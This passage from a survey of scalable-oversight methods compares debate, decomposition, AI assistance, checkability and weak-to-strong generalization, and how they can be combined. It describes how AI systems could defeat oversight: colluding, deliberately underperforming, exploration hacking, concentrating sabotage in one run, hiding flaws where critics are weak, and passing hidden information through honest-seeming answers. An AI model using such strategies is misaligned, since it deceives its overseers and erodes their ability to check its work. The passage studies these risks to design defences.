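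|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, except formal proofs | If the judge supplied the labels |
| Collusion between models | If models answer the parts | Yes | Yes | If a model does the checking | If a model supplied the labels |
| Deliberate underperformance | If models answer the parts | If both sides hold back | Yes | Mainly lost output | Yes |
| No checkable structure | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Less directly |
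| Large capability gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except formal proofs | Yes |

When a task is decomposed, a biased judge can repeat the same mistake across the subtasks. In a debate, the AIs can steer the argument towards whatever the judge reliably gets wrong. An assistant may point out what a biased evaluator overlooks, but the evaluator can ignore it. A person who approves steps or explanations has preferences that an AI can exploit, unlike the proof checker Lean. A model that learns from the judge's labels may also learn the bias. Labels based on decades of patient records would mostly avoid this.

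Collusion requires at least two models. Copies answering different subquestions could support each other's false answers, though people answering them would not take part. Two debaters could agree not to mention the footnote on page 140, and an assistant could omit it to protect the report's author. A model that checks explanations could accept bad ones, but a fixed proof checker can't collude. A colluding teacher could mislead a student through its labels, while using settled cases involves no second model.

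A model deliberately underperforms when it does worse than it could to serve some aim of its own. In a decomposition, it could give a careless answer to the one subquestion that matters. Debate discourages this because a debater that holds back loses, unless its opponent also holds back. An assistant that withholds a flaw looks the same as one that missed it. An AI that has to produce proofs can refuse to find one, but it can't make a false statement pass, so the developers mainly lose useful work. Generalization is very vulnerable, because a model could judge every settled report correctly and then give wrong verdicts on new drugs, where nobody can check them.

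Some judgements, such as a toxicologist's sense that a pattern of side effects is wrong, can't be broken into parts that others can check. Decomposition then yields no small questions for people to answer. A debater may know the truth but have nothing to show the judge. An assistant can warn that something seems wrong, but the reviewer can't verify the warning. A requirement that work be checkable rules out such judgements altogether. Generalization can still produce a verdict if enough similar cases have trusted labels, but nobody can confirm it.

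When an AI is much more capable than its overseers, the people splitting up its report may not think of the question that would expose a flaw in it. Dung and Mai don't count this against iterated amplification, because in that method how the person splits tasks determines what the AI learns. That defence doesn't apply when the team is checking an AI that learned its skills elsewhere. A debate judge may be unable to follow the decisive argument, and an assistant strong enough to help may be as hard to check as the author. Explanations stop helping when the reader is too weak, but Lean can check a proof from an author of any ability. Students trained on labels from much weaker teachers often recovered little of the performance gap, as in the chess experiments.

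These conditions also tend to occur together. A much more capable model can produce work that has less structure for people to check, and it is probably better at recognising tests and coordinating with other models. Two methods could therefore fail at the same time even if their entries in the table differ.

Developers could partly measure how often two methods fail together by running both on the same reports with known flaws and counting the flawed reports that both miss. If each method misses 10% of 400 flawed reports, both should miss about four of the same reports if their errors are independent, and about 22 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

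## Which families can be combined?

When verdicts are unreliable, developers can try to improve them or try to train a model that does better than the verdicts it learned from. Ansh draws this division in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and argues that researchers should treat the two approaches as one research direction. Developers use decomposition, adversarial argument, AI assistance and checkability constraints to get better verdicts on the drug report. With generalization, they accept that some verdicts are wrong and try to keep the model from learning the mistakes.

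Each approach eases the other's main difficulty. Good verdicts take a lot of reviewer time. If a reviewer with assistants needs ten days per report, 2,000 reviewer-days yield verdicts on only 200 of 50,000 reports. A model that generalizes well from those verdicts could judge the other 49,800. Better verdicts also narrow the gap between teacher and student, which matters because in chess, students recovered little of that gap when it was wide.

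Researchers have mostly studied oversight and generalization separately, partly because oversight experiments need a weak model that can follow a debate or use an assistant, while generalization experiments are most interesting when the weak model is far behind the strong one. Burns and colleagues, for example, used a GPT-2-level teacher, which was much too weak to judge a debate.

A combination can add an assumption or remove one, depending on how developers connect the parts. Suppose assisted reviewers give sound verdicts with probability 80%, and a model extends sound verdicts correctly with probability 80%. A chain of the two works only if both steps do, so its probability of working is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If developers run two methods side by side, each with an 80% probability of working, at least one works with probability 96% if their failures are independent. But when the results disagree,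 developers still have to find out which one is wrong.

### Careful verdicts on a few reports

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2023) proposes a chain of this kind. People rate a sample of work with help from AI assistants. Developers then train their most powerful model on these ratings, using the best generalization method they have, and
use it to supply the reward for everything else. The assistants improve the ratings, and generalization extends them to work that people did not rate. Both assumptions still have to hold, but each method has to extend the overseer less than it would alone.

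Leike gave rough figures for how much less. The target was a model with up to 10,000 times the effective training computation of a human-level one, a number Leike called an educated guess. If simple generalization covers a factor of 10, and checking work being easier than producing it covers another 10 to 100, then assistance or debate has to cover the remaining 10 to 100.

Other families can replace the assistants. People could judge a sample of debates, and a model could learn to predict their verdicts on new ones. Or developers could split a task as far as possible and have a model trained on human preferences judge the smallest pieces.

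Ansh suggests letting a reviewer read a model's critiques of two drafts, pick the better draft and record their confidence in the choice. Developers would then train only on the confident choices. This filter helps only if reviewers know when they are right, and the confident judges in Carro and colleagues' debates were often wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a different filter, which uses a model's internal activity to predict which weak labels are correct. It is motivated by the concern that confidently wrong labels can disrupt a student's learning when new cases differ from the training cases.

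Another of Ansh's proposals has a strong model imitate a team of a person and several copies of a weaker model. The developers add random errors to the team's answers, hoping that the strong model will learn the task rather than how to simulate the team. The added errors would not remove any mistake the team makes consistently.

Leike is uneasy about relying on generalization where nobody can check the result, and calls it a "leap of faith". A very capable model could notice when its work can no longer be checked and start misbehaving then. Leike therefore also suggests using generalization only as a check. Developers would train the model that writes the drug report with assisted reviewers, then score its reports with a separate model that had generalized from human labels. With enough such checks, a model that passes them all is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each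 added check raises the ability such a liar would need.

Ansh would have models generalize from one subject to another instead of from easier problems to harder ones. Some subjects may be as hard as the one developers care about but much easier to check, perhaps because people have worked on them for longer. Ansh's tentative example is training a model on the design of secure cryptography to prepare it for AI safety research. The labels would then be good and the difficulty similar, so only the subject would change. Ansh thinks this is probably easier than generalizing to harder problems, but far from guaranteed to work.

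### Using debates to produce labels

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tested combining debate with generalization. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued for three turns over whether an answer was correct. Four 7-billion-parameter teacher models each read a different debate on every question and learned from the correct answers how to judge it. The 14-billion-parameter model then trained on new questions, with the average of the teachers' predictions as labels.

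| Questions | Teacher without debate | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, labels from debates | Student, correct labels | PGR, ordinary → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44 → 0.76 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51 → 0.69 |
| Everyday reasoning | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30 → 0.57 |
| Chat preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35 → 0.70 |

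The PGR figures make the improvement look larger than it is. Debate raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points over ordinary weak labels, because there was little room for improvement. The last row provides almost no evidence about oversight, because even the student with correct labels barely beat the score of about 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

Most of the gain came from using several different debates. With one teacher and one debate per question, the student's accuracy rose by at most 0.2 points. Using four teachers who had all read the same debate added at most another 0.2 points. Lang and colleagues did not test four teachers without debates, so it is hard to say exactly how much the arguments contributed. When consultancy or a one-turn version of market making replaced debate, the student was about as accurate as it was with ordinary labels.

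Debate usually depends on the truth sounding more convincing, but this design only requires that true and false cases differ in some way a teacher can learn from settled questions. An earlier method, in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), relied more directly on persuasion, because the weak model read both sides' final explanations and its verdict became the label.

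More accurate labels do not always produce a more accurate student, however. Suppose a drug causes a side effect in 4% of patients, and a student can learn only one rate per drug. An unaided reviewer estimates 1% from one report and 7% from another, for a mean squared error of 9. An assisted reviewer estimates 5% both times, for a mean squared error of 1. A student that averages the labels learns the correct rate of 4% from the unaided reviewer, but 5% from the assisted one.

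Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for a simple class of students. A supervisor's value depends on the errors the student can absorb, and even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal which supervisor is better. Some trusted labels can settle the choice, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors are compared, not on how complex the student is. Developers who add debate or assistants to a labelling process should therefore compare the resulting students on settled cases, not only the labels.

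### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Debate can also be combined with decomposition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one AI splits its claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Its opponent either disputes one of the smaller claims or wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the debate continues, the first AI splits the disputed claim in the same way. A person judges only the final claim.

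Suppose the author claims that most of 12 trials found the drug safe, and lists eight that did. If the claim is false, at most six trials found the drug safe, so at least two of the eight entries are wrong. An opponent that picks one of the eight at random has at least a 25% chance of picking a wrong one. If the author had listed only seven, a single wrong entry could overturn the conclusion, and the opponent might instead object that the conclusion depends on every entry being right.

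With three levels of splitting, the chance of following a lie all the way down is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64, so about 190 debates would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking the whole tree would require judging 12³ = 1,728 claims.

Combining decomposition with debate removes an assumption from each. People no longer have to check every piece, and the opponent no longer has to know where the flaw is. However, the argument must still hold despite a few small errors, as in prover-estimator debate. The new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other side does.

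People still have to judge the final claims correctly. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. A substantially better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts.

### Critics for checkable work

Critics should find flaws more easily in work set out in checkable steps. Li and colleagues point to Shao and colleagues (2025), who trained models for mathematical reasoning on a large scale by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. The second critic discourages the first from inventing flaws.

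The checker probably has to keep learning too. In the first few rounds of Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored at least as well as the helpful prover's right ones. Retraining the verifier each round made it harder to fool.

Requiring a checkable form can also lower the quality of the work. Kenton and colleagues had their generator write numbered steps of limited length, with a judge but no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly, perhaps because the model's effort went into the format instead of the mathematics. Kim and Lee largely avoided this problem by using a separate translator.

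### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

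The plan draws on most of the families. Debate trains the AI to answer honestly, and the debaters follow one branch of a decomposed argument. A model trained on human verdicts stands in for the human judge and must generalize from those verdicts. Another copy of the AI serves as a checker, and the developers use a paper only if it passes every one of several debates.

| What the developers must show | What could support it | What is still missing |
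|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AIs to play the debate game about as well as they can | A proof that training can find good strategies, and signs that more training brings little improvement | Assurance that the AIs aren't deliberately avoiding strategies that would win |
| AIs that play well are rarely wrong | A proof that one debate gives the same result as arguing out every branch, and trial debates to measure judges' errors | Evidence about people's systematic errors where nobody knows the answer, and about whether real arguments are stable |
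| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training on the AI's actual work | A replacement for settings where a single error is too costly |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance that separate runs can't coordinate, and a defence against subtly misleading papers |

Buhl and colleagues consider the gap in the first row major. An AI that never tries a certain counterargument earns no reward for it, so training can't reinforce it, a problem called *exploration hacking*. One possible test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

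Kenton and colleagues have since provided some encouraging evidence. They instructed the generator to give wrong answers and then trained it as usual. It learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a mild test, and it provides little evidence about a model whose resistance to training doesn't come from an instruction.

The second claim holds only if the slow, complete debate that Irving described reaches the truth. Even that debate could fail if an AI uses a word in different senses in different branches, because people judge each branch separately.

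For the third and fourth claims, the setting matters as much as the training. Buhl and colleagues bound the total harm, up to a constant factor, by

D × (k√T + εT)

where D is the most harm one decision can do, k is the number of decisions between training updates, T is the total number of decisions, and ε is the share of errors that debate training leaves. The first term grows more slowly than the number of decisions, but the second grows in step with it. A low error rate therefore isn't enough if D is large.

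Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes five bad actions in one run. If bad actions occur independently, only about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But an AI that took no bad actions in four runs and five in the next would have the same average rate, and would succeed at sabotage in 20% of runs. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to concentrate bad actions in one run, although copies of the same model might behave alike without communicating.

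Correct answers might not be enough either. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that a debater can win honestly and still choose among acceptable statements to serve a hidden aim. In their mathematical model, the debater slightly adjusts its probability estimates to pass on unrequested information. The adjustments are too small to change the verdict, but the information can add up over many rounds. An adviser on the drug report could similarly steer the reviewer towards one manufacturer by choosing which true facts to mention. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent small deviations across rounds, which limits this particular trick but gives the judge more work.

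Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The later protocol by Li and colleagues would strengthen the second row, since it makes honesty the best strategy on every question, but it does not address the gaps about exploration and human error.

### When combining methods makes things worse

Training an author against a critic can teach the author where to hide flaws. Suppose a critic catches 90% of flaws in tables but only 20% of flaws in footnotes. A flaw then has a 10% chance of getting through in a table and an 80% chance in a footnote, so training rewards hiding it in a footnote eight times as often. Developers can retrain the critic or keep a different check out of training. That check stops being independent once developers use its scores to choose models.

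Bad arguments can also corrupt the labels a model is supposed to generalize from. In one pairing of Qwen models, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may occur because harder problems mislead both models, but a student model trained on these verdicts would still learn from the judge's errors.

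EleutherAI points out that a student can fit its labels better by learning the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. The mistakes that skilled debaters lead a judge to make may be particularly easy to learn. For example, if a judge consistently favours long critiques, length will predict the labels, and a student can learn that pattern without understanding the arguments.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) proves that a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes. In its model, the debaters learn only what the judge concluded from each debate, never the correct answer. For any d above 1, there are problems where a learner can keep its mistakes to at most d if every verdict is right, but must make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 200 mistakes.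 Learning from ordinary labels is less fragile, because the share of mistakes can eventually fall to the share of wrong labels. The debate results are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't predict how often real training would go this badly.

The same paper describes problems that opposed debaters can never learn but cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides, while opposed debaters choose arguments to win. Developers might therefore have debaters cooperate to learn the judge's standards and compete to catch lies. However, the cooperation result assumes that both debaters aim for the right answer.

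Dung and Mai see a mismatch in when the methods align a model. Weak-to-strong generalization suits current practice, in which a model acquires most of its abilities before developers align it. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model becomes capable and aligned at the same time. This may be less of an obstacle for debate than it seems, since Kenton and colleagues applied debate to an already capable model and it still reduced reward hacking.

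A combination is hardest to test when the model might be working against it. Ansh suggests having one team train copies of the model to undermine the method while another team tries to make the method work with those copies. This test may be too harsh on generalization methods that read a model's internal activity, because the first team could reshape that activity in ways a real model couldn't. Ansh sees no clear way yet to be confident that such methods would work on a scheming model. Methods that produce better verdicts may be easier to test this way, which is a reason for a combination not to rely on generalization alone.

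In the table below, "tested" means that somebody has run an experiment, even if the results were weak.

| Combination | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition and adversarial argument | Tested | Ought had experts dispute the steps of an argument, with modest results. Li and colleagues' protocol has stronger guarantees, but only on paper. |
| Decomposition and AI assistance | Proposed | In recursive reward modelling, assistants can each evaluate part of the work. |
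| Decomposition and checkability | Tested | Step-by-step training reduced faulty reasoning in school mathematics, but a required step format lowered accuracy for Kenton and colleagues. |
| Decomposition and generalization | Proposed | A strong model could learn from a team's answers without copying all its mistakes. |
| Adversarial argument and AI assistance | In tension | A critic rewarded for winning has little reason to help. Kenton and colleagues' critic ignored its instructions to be an honest broker. |
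| Adversarial argument and checkability | In tension | Short critiques kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, but they leave little room to explain subtle flaws. |
| Adversarial argument and generalization | Tested | Labels from several debates slightly improved students, but corrupted verdicts can spread through training. |
| AI assistance and checkability | Tested | Quotations without an AI verdict helped inexperienced raters in Jain and colleagues' study, but not practised ones. |
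| AI assistance and generalization | Proposed | Assisted reviewers could label a small sample and a model could extend their verdicts to the rest. |
| Checkability and generalization | In tension | Generalization is most useful for work nobody can check, which a strict checkability rule forbids. Developers could still use them on different tasks. |
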